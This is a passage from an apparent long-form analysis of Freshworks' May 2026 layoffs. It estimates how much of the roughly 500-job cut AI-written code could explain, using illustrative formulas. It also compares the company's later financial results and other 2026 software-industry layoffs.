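Here c is the share of working time that engineers spend writing code, s is the AI code share, and k is the part of the saving that they lose to instructing the tool, checking its output and fixing its mistakes. The values below are illustrative, and only the rough figure of one half for s comes from Freshworks.

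Suppose engineers spend 35% of their time writing code and the rest on meetings, design, reviewing colleagues' work and dealing with faults. If AI writes half of the code, it would save 17.5% of their time. If they spend 40% of that saved time on prompting, checking and repair, the net saving is 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 10.5%, which is 4.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

If engineers make up 30% of a company's staff, 10.5% of their time is equivalent to about 3% of the company's jobs. Engineers' share of staff at Freshworks appears to be slightly higher. Hivel puts their number at more than 1,500, about a third of the 4,500 employees in the annual report, though the two counts may differ in date and in whom they include. On that basis, AI would free the equivalent of about 160 engineers, or 3.5% of the workforce, compared with the roughly 500 jobs Freshworks cut.

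The company's own claim from 2025 gives the same saving. Prasad reported that AI cut coding time by 30%, which is 10.5% of engineers' total time if coding takes up 35% of it. The match is partly luck, because the 35% is an assumption, but it suggests that the inputs are not wildly pessimistic for the tools of early 2025.

Newer agents could justify more optimistic assumptions. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding, AI produces 90% of the code, and they lose only 20% of the time saved. AI then frees 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36%, of their time. At Freshworks, that would equal the work of 540 engineers, slightly more than the entire cut.

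Both results assume that the company wants the same amount of software as before. Companies often want more when it becomes cheaper to make. To allow for this, multiply the engineering time still needed by 1.12, which represents 12% more software:

| | Moderate inputs | Generous inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent coding (c) | 35% | 50% |
| AI code share (s) | 50% | 90% |
| Saving lost (k) | 40% | 20% |
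| Engineers' time freed | 10.5% | 36% |
| Share of all jobs, if engineers are 30% of staff | 3% | 11% |
| Equivalent at Freshworks, with 1,500 engineers | About 160 jobs | 540 jobs |
| Change in engineers needed with 12% more software | +0.2% | −28% |
| Equivalent at Freshworks | About 4 more jobs | About 425 fewer jobs |

With the moderate inputs, the company would use up the whole saving if it wanted 12% more software, and with the generous inputs, if it wanted about 56% more.

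Freshworks was using some of its engineers' time to build more. It launched a cloud version of its Device42 product in March 2026 and planned to spend the rest of the year integrating FireHydrant. On the May call, according to Freshworks' transcript, Woodside announced a tool for customers to build their own AI agents, with 20 ready-made workflows, and a gateway to connect outside models such as Claude to Freshservice. These projects could have kept all of the company's engineers busy. Freshworks could also have decided that it had enough projects and used the rest of the time saved to cut costs.

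The formula leaves out savings on work other than writing code. Freshworks had automated much of its testing, and Kathirvel used Copilot to explain unfamiliar code that she would otherwise have had to ask a colleague about. In the moderate case, if AI also saved 10% of the 65% of engineers' time not spent writing code, the total saving would rise from 10.5% to 17%, or about 255 jobs.

The formula may also overstate the effect. It treats every line as equally hard to write, while AI tends to do best on routine code that an engineer would have finished quickly anyway. It also measures the saving against using no AI, although Freshworks' engineers had been using these tools since at least early 2025. By May 2026 the company had already used part of that saving, perhaps by growing in 2025 with hardly any extra staff, and only the rest could justify new cuts.

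Managers also have to merge teams and reassign work before four spare hours a week for each of 1,500 people can become 160 unneeded jobs, which makes the memo's "flatter structure" relevant.

AI writing half the code could therefore account for anywhere from none of the lost jobs to a couple of hundred, depending mostly on how much more software Freshworks wanted. To account for all 500, AI would have had to free about a third of its engineers' time, and almost everyone who left would have had to be an engineer. Woodside also attributed the cuts to overlapping sales teams and to automation elsewhere in the company, which rules that out.

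## How much of the cut Freshworks' own reasons put down to AI

Freshworks' managers explained the job cuts to staff, Reuters and investors between 5 and 14 May. They mentioned AI each time, but with staff and investors they usually began with the reorganisation of sales, whereas most headlines began with AI.

### The memo's three reasons

In the memo Freshworks published, Woodside wrote that "the pace of the AI era and recent internal changes" had altered how the company needed to operate. The three reasons he then gave for the cuts depend on AI to very different degrees.

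The reason involving sales, marketing and support goes back to the March merger of the sales teams. On 5 March Freshworks (2026) announced that Ian Tickle, until then head of field operations, would lead the merged teams as chief revenue officer. Mika Yamamoto, the chief integrated customer growth officer, left as a result. Woodside said a single leader would speed up growth, and the announcement mentioned AI only in describing the company's products. The May cuts seem to have extended the same merger to lower levels of the organisation. A company that combines two sales organisations usually needs fewer people, whether or not it uses AI.

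The memo's paragraph on product and engineering is mostly about speed. Woodside wrote that AI-written code had "accelerated how we innovate" and that a flatter structure would help teams move even faster. He didn't write that Freshworks needed fewer engineers, but he came close to saying so to analysts later that day.

The company-wide reason is the hardest to classify because Woodside credited "technology, systems, and AI" with taking over manual tasks and handoffs between teams, without separating the three. He gave this as a reason for removing management layers and centralising functions.

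| Part of the company | What changed | Does it depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, marketing and support | One leader; a separate CX team; field sales staff only for EX | No |
| Product and engineering | AI tools produce or help with over half the code | Yes |
| Product and engineering | Flatter structure and common hubs | Partly at most |
| Whole company | Systems take over manual tasks | Partly |
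| Whole company | Fewer management layers and centralised functions | Partly at most |

Companies were cutting layers of management long before they had AI coding tools. AI might let one manager oversee more people, but Woodside did not make that argument.

### What Woodside told Hynes

"Why the decision to restructure now?" Hynes, the Canaccord analyst, asked after hearing the strong first-quarter results, according to the transcript from Freshworks.

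Woodside began with sales. Freshworks had divided its effort fairly evenly between inbound sales, which bring in most CX customers, and outbound sales, which it uses for EX. It was now moving people and spending towards EX. Later in the call he told Alex Zukin of Wolfe Research that the CX team was "no longer chasing micro deals". Dropping the smallest customers reduces sales and support work without any use of AI.

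The second reason was AI in product development. Woodside said Freshworks had spent a year to eighteen months building AI into its software development, and that this was changing how fast it could build products and how many people it needed to build them. This is the most direct link anyone at Freshworks made between AI-written code and the number of staff. Woodside said the same was true of many other software companies. He did not say how many of the 500 job cuts it explained.

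He covered his third reason, automation and AI across the rest of the business, in one sentence. He concluded, "All of those things contributed to the decision."

That order is not necessarily a ranking by number of jobs. Woodside and Sloat had both used it in their prepared remarks, as had the memo, so they had probably settled on it beforehand. But a chief executive who wanted investors to see the cut mainly as a result of AI would be unlikely to have started with the sales organisation.

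### Sloat's account a week later

Sloat attributed less of the cut to AI. On 12 May, Scott Berg, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, asked him how Freshworks would keep the layoffs from disrupting sales. According to Freshworks' *Needham Technology Media Consumer Conference* (2026), Sloat answered that much of the reorganisation was "driven around go-to-market changes", meaning changes in sales and marketing. If anything, he expected to spend more on EX field sales.

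Berg later asked where higher profit margins would come from. Sloat said the reorganisation had started with treating EX and CX differently, and managers had then looked at the rest of the company. He said that Freshworks, perhaps because of its roots in India, had tended to "solve problems by hiring people" when it needed better systems. It had since invested in those systems and no longer needed some of its manual processes. He mentioned the company's own use of AI last, and said AI was changing every company.

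Two days later, he told investors in Freshworks' *Investor Meeting* (2026) that the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on internal systems over eighteen months. He said these "aren't necessarily AI investments" but "just core systems".

That remark weakens the case that the memo's third reason was about AI. Woodside had told Rooprai that automation had reduced "rote work that technology can take care of". Some of that technology was evidently ordinary business software, though a reader in 2026 would naturally assume it was AI. Such software might, for example, send a signed contract straight to the billing team so that nobody has to retype it, and a company could have bought it in 2015.

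### What the headlines left out

Rooprai reported for Reuters that the decision "was driven partly by AI use in product and engineering", along with the automation of routine work. This is a fair account of what Woodside said, and "partly" is important, but the article did not name the merging of sales teams as the other cause. It mentioned the merged teams further down, only as a source of savings. Quartz (2026) did the same.

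Some headlines left out the qualification. The headline of JBizNews' *Freshworks Cuts 11% Of Workforce* joined the layoffs and the quotation about code with "as". Anyone who read only that headline would have concluded that Freshworks was dismissing programmers because AI now wrote the software. HRKatha and Entrepreneur India also mentioned AI in their headlines, but not code.

Outlook Business called the cuts a restructuring in its headline and linked them to a search for profit across the SaaS industry "amid slower enterprise spending". The search for profit fits Freshworks well, but slower spending fits less well, given EX's record contracts.

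Woodside is partly responsible for the emphasis on AI. He gave Reuters a short, striking sentence about code, which most editors would quote over his jargon-filled paragraph explaining the sales changes.

### The evidence for AI as a cause

Woodside's statement is the best evidence that AI mattered. He knew how the company had chosen which jobs to cut, and he told investors on a recorded call that AI was changing how many people it needed. He also had a reason to emphasise AI, because Freshworks benefits from appearing to use it well. The company sells AI products, and its shares had fallen with those of other software companies over fears that AI would replace them. On 14 May he also told investors that AI was helping the business grow. This motive makes his statement somewhat weaker evidence, but it is hardly a reason to dismiss it.

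The sales reorganisation explains the timing of the layoffs much better than AI does. Tickle had taken over two months earlier, and Freshworks launched its separate CX team on the day of the layoffs. The timing is also loosely consistent with an effect from AI, because coding tools had improved a great deal over the eighteen months Woodside described, and Freshworks could have waited until the savings were large enough to act on. But such a gradual change could explain a cut in almost any month of 2026.

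Freshworks' earlier layoffs also suggest that AI was not the main reason for the cut. Sloat told investors on 14 May that the company had reduced its headcount by 20% over the last couple of years. The two large rounds of layoffs in that period removed about 1,160 jobs, 57% of them in 2024, before management cited AI as a reason.

### The evidence for other causes

CX growth was slowing. At the Needham event, Berg said from memory that it was 7% in the third quarter of 2025, 5% in the fourth and 4% in the first quarter of 2026, excluding currency movements, and Sloat did not correct him.

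Freshworks was also simplifying its CX products. Sloat said in the transcript from Freshworks that its engineers had been building across five of them and that the company was moving customers onto one. He wanted the CX product organisation to become "much leaner". Five products need more maintenance than one, so Freshworks had a reason to employ fewer CX engineers even if AI had written none of the code.

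Falling profit was another reason for management to act. Kirkpatrick (2026) pointed out in *Freshworks Q1 FY 2026 Earnings* that the non-GAAP operating margin fell from 23.6% in the first quarter of 2025 to 17.9% a year later. Non-GAAP operating profit fell 12% to $41.0 million, even though revenue grew.

At its investor day in September 2025, Freshworks set a target of reaching GAAP profitability between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Freshworks (FRSH) Investor Day 2025 summary*. It made a profit for 2025 as a whole but returned to a loss in the first quarter of 2026.

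Nine days after the layoffs, Freshworks raised its 2028 targets for operating margin and free cash flow margin by four percentage points each. It also promised shareholders that it would reduce share-based pay to 13% or 14% of revenue by 2028, instead of the 18% to 20% it had previously planned. When Sloat explained how the company would do this, he first cited careful management of headcount.

The pressure from investors is visible but hard to measure. Sloat said the shares were "clearly trading at a discount" to those of similar companies. At the same meeting, Matt VanVliet of Cantor Fitzgerald asked why Freshworks kept CX at all, and why it could not "strip out a lot of the excess costs" and earn more than the 30% operating margin it planned there. Woodside replied that 30% was this year's figure and might rise. He defended keeping CX, saying that nearly half of the company's top 50 customers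 used both product families and that the two shared some underlying technology. VanVliet's question came too late to have influenced the layoffs, but Freshworks had presumably heard similar ones before.

Profit targets and AI can both cause the same job loss. A target gives managers a reason to spend less, and AI may be why they think they can lose an engineer without delaying a product. Whether Freshworks used any savings from AI to cut jobs or to build more software depended partly on what it had promised investors.

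Analysts paid more attention to sales and profit than to code. Kirkpatrick, of the research firm Futurum, tied the layoffs to both merged sales coverage and AI-assisted coding. He described CX growth as "more managed for efficiency than maximized for expansion" and the CX business as increasingly there to fund EX. Berg worried mainly that sales would suffer. No analyst asked about the AI code share on the May results call, at the Needham event or at the investor meeting, which suggests that they did not consider it the key to the company's costs.

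### Which jobs each explanation predicts

A list of the lost jobs by function would go a long way towards testing these explanations, because they predict different losses.

| Explanation | Jobs most likely to go | What Freshworks has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Programmers and testers in both EX and CX | A flatter engineering structure, but no number of jobs |
| Automation of internal work | Finance, HR and administrative staff; managers who coordinated between teams | Fewer management layers and centralised functions |
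| Merged sales organisation | Sales, marketing and support staff | Overlapping roles in all three areas |
| Slow CX growth | CX staff of every kind, including engineers | A CX team based in India and a leaner product organisation |
| Profit targets | Expensive staff in any department | Average restructuring cost of about $14,000 a person |

The low restructuring cost is mild evidence that Freshworks didn't simply cut its most expensive employees. Sloat also said that the reorganisation had "impacted every single function", so neither engineering nor sales took the whole cut. But his statement would be true whether 450 of the 500 people had worked in sales and support or half had been engineers.

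In the second-quarter accounts from Freshworks (2026), research and development spending fell by 11% from the first quarter, sales and marketing by 5%, and general and administrative spending by 6%. This might suggest that engineering lost the largest share of its staff.

The drop is too large for the layoffs to explain, however. The three budgets fell by a combined $13.8 million. Even if all 500 people had come off the payroll on 6 May, Freshworks would have had to save nearly $28,000 on each of them in the eight weeks to the end of June, or about $180,000 a year. That is implausible for a company with most of its staff in India. The budgets also include pay in shares. The costs that Freshworks leaves out of its non-GAAP profit, apart from the restructuring charge, fell by about $6 million between the two quarters. The cost of new EX sales staff would also have offset some of the savings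 from the sales jobs that were cut. The accounts are therefore little help in working out who left.

Freshworks would probably have cut jobs in May 2026 even without AI coding tools. It had merged its sales organisation, limited its ambitions for CX and promised higher profits while its margin was falling. AI probably made the cut bigger, mainly in engineering and perhaps in administration. It seems less likely that AI alone would have led Freshworks to dismiss 11% of its staff if it had left its sales teams and CX plans unchanged.

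The number of EX engineers laid off would be better evidence of AI's share of the cut than the total number of engineers laid off, because the move from five CX products to one could also have eliminated engineering jobs. Freshworks was putting more money into its EX products, so if it laid off many of their engineers, AI would be the most likely reason.

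## What happened at Freshworks from June to November 2026

Freshworks became much more profitable in the six months after the layoffs, while its underlying revenue growth barely changed. Woodside had told Rooprai that the company would reinvest the savings in EX. It kept spending on EX, but by September a good part of the savings had probably gone to profit.

### Changes in CX and at the top

Freshworks had finished moving its CX teams to India by 1 July. Most of the team was already there, Woodside told analysts, according to the company's August transcript. He put more emphasis on which customers the company pursued. Freshworks had once taken almost anyone, and many of the smallest customers soon left. The new team was going after mid-sized companies and the larger small businesses, and trying harder to keep them.

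Matt VanVliet of Cantor Fitzgerald asked how much of the efficiency gain in CX came from the company's own use of AI. Woodside discussed CX and AI separately. On CX, he talked about the single team in India, the choice of customers and the move to one product, Freshdesk Omni, which over 90% of Freshdesk customers had now made. On AI, he mentioned faster software development and an AI agent that answers customers' billing emails. The agent handled about 30% of those questions by itself when Freshworks switched it on. Woodside credited AI with helping profits but gave no amount, and called it "maybe a little less dramatic than it was a year ago" because staff had got used to it. His answer suggests that the CX savings came mainly from the reorganisation.

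Freshworks also hired a chief product and technology officer, Ryan Manning, who was due to start on 10 August, according to Constellation Research's *Freshworks strong Q2 highlights power of focus* (2026). He had been chief product officer at BMC Helix and had earlier worked at ServiceNow. Both companies compete with Freshservice, so the appointment fits Freshworks' focus on EX.

Neither Woodside nor Sloat gave a headcount or updated the claim about AI-written code on the August call. The layoffs should have left about 4,000 employees, not counting any new hires. The next annual report will probably give the headcount at the end of 2026, but it will include people who joined through acquisitions.

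There is little sign that the cuts delayed product development. By August more than 1,000 customers were using the tool for building AI agents that Freshworks had launched in May, though the company was not yet charging for it. The clearest possible delay, a short one at most, was in building FireHydrant into Freshservice. In August Woodside expected to do this later in the year. *What Freshworks (FRSH) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Johansen, 2026) reports that by November the company expected to finish around the end of the year or early in 2027.

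### Higher profits, slower EX growth

The third-quarter figures below come from Johansen and the earlier ones from Freshworks.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ million) | 228.6 | 237.4 | 245.4 |
| Revenue growth over a year | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| Growth without currency movements | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| Non-GAAP operating profit ($ million) | 41.0 | 55.9 | 73.2 |
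| Non-GAAP operating margin | 18% | 24% | 30% |
| GAAP net income ($ million) | −4.8 | 3.2 | 18.3 |
| EX ARR ($ million) | Over 540 | 567 | 588 |
| EX growth without currency movements | 25% | 24% | 22% |
| CX ARR ($ million) | Over 395 | 400 | 404 |
| CX growth without currency movements | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Reported revenue growth eased from 16% to 14%, mostly because exchange rates had raised it in the first half of the year but no longer did so in the third quarter. A change in what customers buy may also have held revenue back. Sloat said the new cloud version of the company's product for tracking computers and software was leading to fewer purchases of the older Device42 version, which customers install themselves. Freshworks books revenue from such licences when it delivers them, but spreads revenue from a cloud subscription over the contract.

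EX slowed more clearly. In August Sloat still expected its ARR to grow by a mid-twenties percentage, but two analysts doubted it. Taylor McGinnis of UBS asked about the slip in growth from 25% to 24%. Alex Zukin of Wolfe Research pointed out that EX had added less new ARR than a year earlier and would have to speed up in the second half to meet the forecast. Sloat attributed the dip to "a little bit of noise". Growth then fell to 22%. Existing EX customers, excluding those with older Device42 contracts, were paying a little over 9% more than a year earlier, compared with 11% in the second quarter.

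Freshworks did better with larger customers. Makhana Mornings' *Freshworks' billion-dollar milestone puts larger customers in focus* (2026) reported that 1,821 customers were paying more than $100,000 a year, up 25%. New EX customers were also spending 35% more on average than new EX customers a year earlier. Freshworks takes months to close large sales, so it is too early to blame the layoffs for the slowdown or to expect much from any money they freed for EX.

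The second-quarter profit was Freshworks' first of 2026. Constellation Research described it as the company's first under GAAP, but Freshworks had also made a profit in 2025. The layoffs can have contributed little to it, because they added $7.0 million of costs to the quarter, probably more than they saved in its remaining eight weeks. An $11.4 million fall in share-based pay from a year earlier helped more. Sloat attributed some of that fall to the end of share grants dating from the 2021 stock market listing. In the third quarter, without the severance costs of the second, net income rose to $18.3 million.

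### Torii, Robusta and $1 billion of ARR

Freshworks had $992 million of ARR at the end of September and passed $1 billion soon afterwards. Two acquisitions in October may have supplied some of the roughly $8 million it still needed. It bought Torii, whose software tracks the applications and AI services a company pays for, and Robusta, whose AI agents investigate the cause of an outage and suggest a fix. Sloat expected the two to add $8 million to $10 million of ARR by the end of the year. Freshworks had added about $25 million in the third quarter, so it would have passed $1 billion within weeks even without them.

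The price of Robusta is not public (Salivio, 2026, *Freshworks buys Robusta Dev to boost Freshservice AI*). Robusta's founders and staff joined Freshworks. Both purchases extend Freshservice, so they count as investment in EX, but a test of the reinvestment claim based only on operating costs will leave out their purchase prices, which aren't recorded as operating costs.

The purchases also illustrate the limits of faster coding. Freshworks' engineers release software every two weeks, so the company could in principle have built both products itself. Instead, it paid for working software, existing customers and people who already understood the problem.

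### How far costs fell

The company's non-GAAP running costs are its revenue minus its non-GAAP operating profit. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 is based on the revenue of $215.1 million and non-GAAP operating profit of $45.2 million that Freshworks (2025) reported.

| Running costs ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 149.9 | 187.7 | +25% |
| Second quarter | 159.8 | 181.4 | +14% |
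| Third quarter | 169.9 | 172.2 | +1% |

Costs fell by about $15.5 million between the first and third quarters of 2026. They rose by $20 million over the same months of 2025, so the fall is unlikely to be seasonal. Operating profit rose by $32.2 million over the same two quarters of 2026, with nearly half of the increase coming from lower costs and the rest from higher revenue.

The layoffs probably can't account for the whole fall. A fall of $15.5 million a quarter is $124,000 a year for each of the 500 people laid off, which is a lot for a mostly Indian workforce. If an employee costs $35,000 a year in India and $160,000 elsewhere, and 350 of the 500 worked in India, the layoffs would save about $36 million a year, or $9 million a quarter. The saving would be about $4 million a quarter if everyone had worked in India, and about $12 million if half had worked elsewhere. These salaries are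 guesses, but they would have to be quite high for the saving to reach $15.5 million.

So Freshworks presumably saved money in other ways too. It may have left vacancies open or spent less on events and outside suppliers. Exchange rates could also have helped, because the company pays many of its staff in rupees. If $60 million of its quarterly costs were in rupees and the rupee fell by 5% against the dollar, its costs in dollars would drop by about $3 million even if its spending in rupees stayed the same.

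Acquisitions don't explain the fall. FireHydrant cost $88.7 million, according to Quartr's *Freshworks (FRSH) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Freshworks bought it in January, so its costs are in each of the first three quarters of 2026, though its added staff do make the comparison with 2025 look worse. Torii and Robusta joined Freshworks after the third quarter had ended.

A company can also lower its non-GAAP costs by paying people more in shares and less in cash. Freshworks doesn't seem to have done this after the layoffs, at least at first. Share-based pay fell from $43.9 million in the first quarter to $37.8 million in the second.

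Costs seem to have fallen more than Freshworks forecast. In August, after the layoffs, the company predicted a third-quarter operating profit of $59 million to $61 million on revenue of about $245 million. That implies costs of about $185 million, slightly more than in the second quarter. Revenue came in almost exactly as predicted, but costs were about $13 million lower. Perhaps Freshworks had planned to spend more on EX and was slow to hire. Or it may just forecast cautiously, since it had also beaten the midpoint of its second-quarter profit forecast by $14 million. Cautious forecasting seems more likely, because beating forecasts every quarter tends to please investors.

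### Whether the savings went into EX

Freshworks' costs fell, though they should have stayed roughly the same if the company had reinvested everything it saved. In August, Sloat came close to admitting that some of the savings had gone to profit, acknowledging that the second-quarter operating profit reflected "the partial impact of restructuring savings".

EX may still have received some of the savings, because the $15.5 million is a net figure. If Freshworks had saved $25 million a quarter and put $9.5 million of it into EX, the net figure would be the same. EX could even have received every dollar saved by the layoffs while unrelated savings accounted for the $15.5 million, although Sloat's remark makes that hard to believe.

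Sloat said the "first use" of the money "is continued investment in EX sales capacity and AI R&D". He said Freshworks had invested in both in the first half and would continue to do so in the second. Freshworks' second-quarter accounts allow a partial check of what he said.

| Running costs ($ million) | Second quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change over the quarter | Change over the year |
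|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | 80.8 | 96.4 | 92.4 | −4% | +14% |
| Research and development | 31.3 | 36.8 | 34.8 | −6% | +11% |
| General and administrative | 19.4 | 23.0 | 21.5 | −7% | +11% |
| Direct costs of providing the software | 28.4 | 31.4 | 32.8 | +4% | +15% |

Sloat was right that Freshworks was spending more on sales and research than a year earlier. But most of the increase came before the layoffs, and both budgets shrank in the quarter of the layoffs. The accounts don't divide either budget between EX and CX, so spending on EX sales could have risen while spending on CX fell by more, as Woodside and Sloat had said they planned. Moving a salesperson from CX to EX would also count as investment in EX without changing any number in the table.

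Freshworks' research budget excludes some software development costs, which accounting rules let a company spread over several years. Freshworks treated $1.5 million this way in the second quarter, compared with $3.4 million in the first quarter and $4.7 million a year earlier. Adding these amounts back gives second-quarter development spending of $36.2 million, which is 10% less than in the first quarter and only 1% more than a year earlier, even though it now includes FireHydrant's engineers. Freshworks was therefore probably spending a little less on the rest of its development than in 2025.

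This is the first hint in the accounts that building software was costing Freshworks less. AI could be the reason, but so could the simpler CX product line, and one quarter of results isn't enough to distinguish between them.

Constellation Research reported from Freshworks' May meeting with analysts that the company was putting 80% of its resources into EX and AI. That is well above EX's 59% share of ARR, but it doesn't show that spending on EX rose. If "resources" means running costs, 80% of the third-quarter total is about $138 million. EX and AI would have received more than that in the first quarter if their share then was above 73%, but Freshworks has given no other figure for how it divides its resources.

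On the most charitable reading, the savings paid for hiring that Freshworks had already done. Its quarterly costs had risen by nearly $38 million in the year to the first quarter of 2026, partly because it was expanding its EX sales force. Cutting jobs elsewhere let it keep those people and still raise its profits. But Woodside's promise to reinvest the savings more naturally suggested new spending, and there was no sign of it in the company's total costs by September.

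### Share buybacks after the layoffs

Freshworks spent $159 million buying back 18.3 million shares in the second quarter, an average of about $8.70 each. That was more than the $127 million it spent on sales, marketing, and research and development combined, excluding stock-based pay. If its costs stay $15.5 million a quarter lower, Freshworks will take about two and a half years to save as much as it spent on the shares.

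The layoff savings can't have paid for the buyback. Freshworks generated $57.7 million of adjusted free cash flow in the quarter, so most of the money came from its reserves, which fell from $843.7 million at the end of 2025 to $665.3 million at the end of June. The board had also authorised the buyback in February, before the layoffs. Freshworks spent slightly less on buybacks in the first half of 2026 ($207 million) than in the first half of 2025 ($227 million), so the job cuts did not bring a jump in payments to shareholders.

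On the August call, Sloat said that Freshworks' first priority was investing in EX and its second was returning spare cash to shareholders. The two are compatible if Freshworks had already funded every EX project it thought worthwhile. It had $665 million left and no debt, so it was not short of money for either. It evidently did not need to cut 500 jobs to afford more EX salespeople, though it may have needed the cuts to hire them and still meet its profit targets.

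The buybacks also lifted adjusted free cash flow per share, management's main measure. In the second quarter, free cash flow rose 6% from a year earlier, but the amount per share rose about 16% because there were 8% fewer shares. The per-share amount rose 40% in the third quarter, and Woodside expected the full year to exceed the target of $0.94.

Sloat told analysts that he wanted everybody at Freshworks to focus on free cash flow per share. That focus gives managers a reason to keep savings as profit. A new EX salesperson reduces free cash flow from the first payday and may not close a large deal for months, while a buyback raises free cash flow per share almost at once.

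## Other software layoffs of 2026 and the evidence on AI and jobs

Freshworks was one of several software companies that cut jobs in 2026 while reorganising around AI. Atlassian cut about 1,600 jobs in March and said it needed money for AI. Monday.com cut about 620 in July and HubSpot about 660 in October, and both denied that savings from AI were the reason. Economists have looked for AI's effect on employment in national data, with mixed results.

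### Three ways AI can lead to layoffs

The most familiar claim is that AI does the work, so a company needs fewer people. Jack Dorsey made it when Block, his payments company, cut 4,000 jobs early in 2026. He told shareholders in a letter quoted in Forbes' *Jack Dorsey Bets 4,000 Jobs That AI Can Replace The Org Chart* (2026) that "a significantly smaller team" using Block's tools could do more. Dorsey said the cuts were not due to weakness in the business, and Block's gross profit had risen 17% in 2025.

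A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI. Computing power and specialist staff are expensive, so a company that wants to keep its total costs steady has to save elsewhere. It could close its events team, for example, even if AI can't do any of that team's work.

AI can also change what a company needs to sell. In February, two CNBC reporters who had never written code used Claude Code to build a working tool for assigning and tracking tasks, and finished before lunch, according to UC Today (2026). Monday.com sells such tools. If customers can build a basic version themselves, the company needs to offer something harder to copy, and the staff who built and sold the old product may not suit the new one.

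These claims lead to different expectations about who leaves and what happens to costs.

| Claim | Who should lose their jobs | What should happen to costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | People whose tasks AI has taken over | They fall, unless the company uses the spare time to produce more |
| AI must be paid for | Anyone the company can manage without | They stay about the same, with less going on salaries and more on AI |
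| AI changes the product | People whose skills suit the old product | They stay about the same, because the company hires while it cuts |

Woodside's remarks about code imply that AI does the work. But Freshworks also planned to spend some of its savings on AI research, which is closer to the claim that companies must cut jobs to pay for AI. A company can make both claims about the same layoff, as Atlassian did.

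### Atlassian, Monday.com and HubSpot

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira and competes with Freshworks in EX, announced on 11 March that it would cut about 10% of its staff. In a memo attached to Atlassian's *Form 8-K* (2026), the chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, said the cuts were meant to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales". He also wanted to reach lasting GAAP profitability sooner. Like Freshworks, Atlassian was growing at the time, with cloud revenue up more than 25%.

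Cannon-Brookes asked in the memo, "Is AI replacing these roles?" He answered that this was not the company's approach, but that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend AI didn't affect which skills it needed, or how many people it needed in some areas. He gave no numbers. So Atlassian mainly claimed that it had to pay for AI, while conceding that AI was doing some of the work.

He had sounded more optimistic about jobs before. The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026) cites his earlier argument that creating technology is "not output-bound", which seems to mean that there is no fixed amount of it to create. On that view, Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, and they would be more efficient. He could still be right, since a company can shrink in 2026 and be larger in 2031. But the layoffs show that faster engineers don't guarantee more jobs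 in the meantime.

The Israeli company Monday.com announced the proportionally largest cut of the three, about 20% of its staff, on 22 July. Its co-chief executive, Eran Zinman, wrote that over nine months the company had moved from helping customers manage work to doing the work for them, using AI agents alongside people. He said the decision was "not made to reduce costs or replace people with AI" (Kovar, 2026, *'Painful Decision'*). Zinman wanted fewer management layers and more independent teams, much as Woodside had in May.

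Zinman also said that the layoffs were not meant to improve profit margins and that Monday.com would reinvest "the vast majority" of the savings. The company expected to keep hiring in important areas through 2026. This promise is fairly testable because, if Monday.com keeps it, its running costs should stay close to what they would have been without the layoffs, whereas Freshworks' fell. But Monday.com's shares had lost more than half their value in 2026, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Monday.com is cutting 20 percent of its workforce*, and investors probably had some influence on the decision.

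HubSpot sells marketing, sales and customer service software, so it overlaps with Freshworks' CX business. Its chief executive, Yamini Rangan, told staff on 6 October that about 7% of them would lose their jobs. According to *HubSpot to cut 660 jobs as the company pivots to AI* (Stan, 2026), she wrote that HubSpot was moving from building software to "delivering outcomes" for customers with AI, and that the decision "is not driven by AI-related efficiencies". Some headlines still gave AI a leading role, though that of *HubSpot Axes 660 Jobs as AI Reshapes Company* (Puri, 2026) also included her denial.

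Rangan's *How we Operate as an AI-first Company* reported that 94% of HubSpot employees used AI every week and had built more than 3,900 AI agents. Those agents presumably saved some labour, but that doesn't contradict her denial about the reason for the layoffs, because a company can use the labour it saves for other work.

HubSpot had other problems. Stan reported that its shares had fallen roughly 45% that year, even though second-quarter revenue rose 20% to nearly $912 million. On 12 November, five weeks after Rangan announced the cuts, Dina (2026) reported in *Co-founder Brian Halligan returns as HubSpot CEO, replacing Rangan* that Rangan was being replaced. Halligan told Bloomberg he did not want HubSpot to be "swallowed up by a private equity firm or shrink".

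The three companies and Freshworks were all growing, and all had seen their shares fall sharply. Management described each cut as a reorganisation, and at least three of the four wanted to move people or money towards AI products. Freshworks stands out mainly because Woodside was willing to say that AI was already reducing the number of people the company needed to build software.

### Why Freshworks' layoffs cost so little

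Freshworks expected to spend about $16,000 for each person it laid off. Atlassian expected a charge of at least $140,000 per job, nearly nine times as much. Dividing each company's forecast by the number of jobs gives these figures:

| | Atlassian | Freshworks | Monday.com | HubSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | About 1,600 | About 500 | About 620 | About 660 |
| Expected charge ($ million) | 225–236 | About 8 | 45–55 | 65–75 |
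| Charge per job | $141,000–148,000 | $16,000 | $73,000–89,000 | $98,000–114,000 |
| Severance and related costs per job | $106,000–109,000 | Nearly all of the charge | $48,000–56,000 | Most of the charge |

Office space accounts for part of the gap. Atlassian's charge included $56 million to $62 million for giving up offices, about a quarter of the total. Excluding that amount, Atlassian's cost per job was still more than six times Freshworks'.

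Location probably matters more. *More Tech Layoffs* (Ekpotu, 2026) reported that about 40% of Atlassian's cuts were in North America, 30% in Australia and 16% in India. A much larger share of Freshworks' cuts were probably in India, where severance costs less, though the company gave no breakdown by country.

Severance terms also differ. Atlassian promised at least 16 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, along with part of the annual bonus and six months of extended health cover for eligible staff. Puri reported that HubSpot would offer up to 30 weeks' pay. Freshworks did not specify a number of weeks in its memo.

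Freshworks eventually recorded about $14,000 per person, which could mean a good package for a mostly Indian group or a poor one for a more expensive group. By a rough calculation, that is nearly 21 weeks' pay for someone who cost the company $35,000 a year in India, which would be generous, but less than five weeks' pay for someone who cost $160,000 a year elsewhere. If 350 of the 500 worked in India, the average is about 10 weeks' pay.

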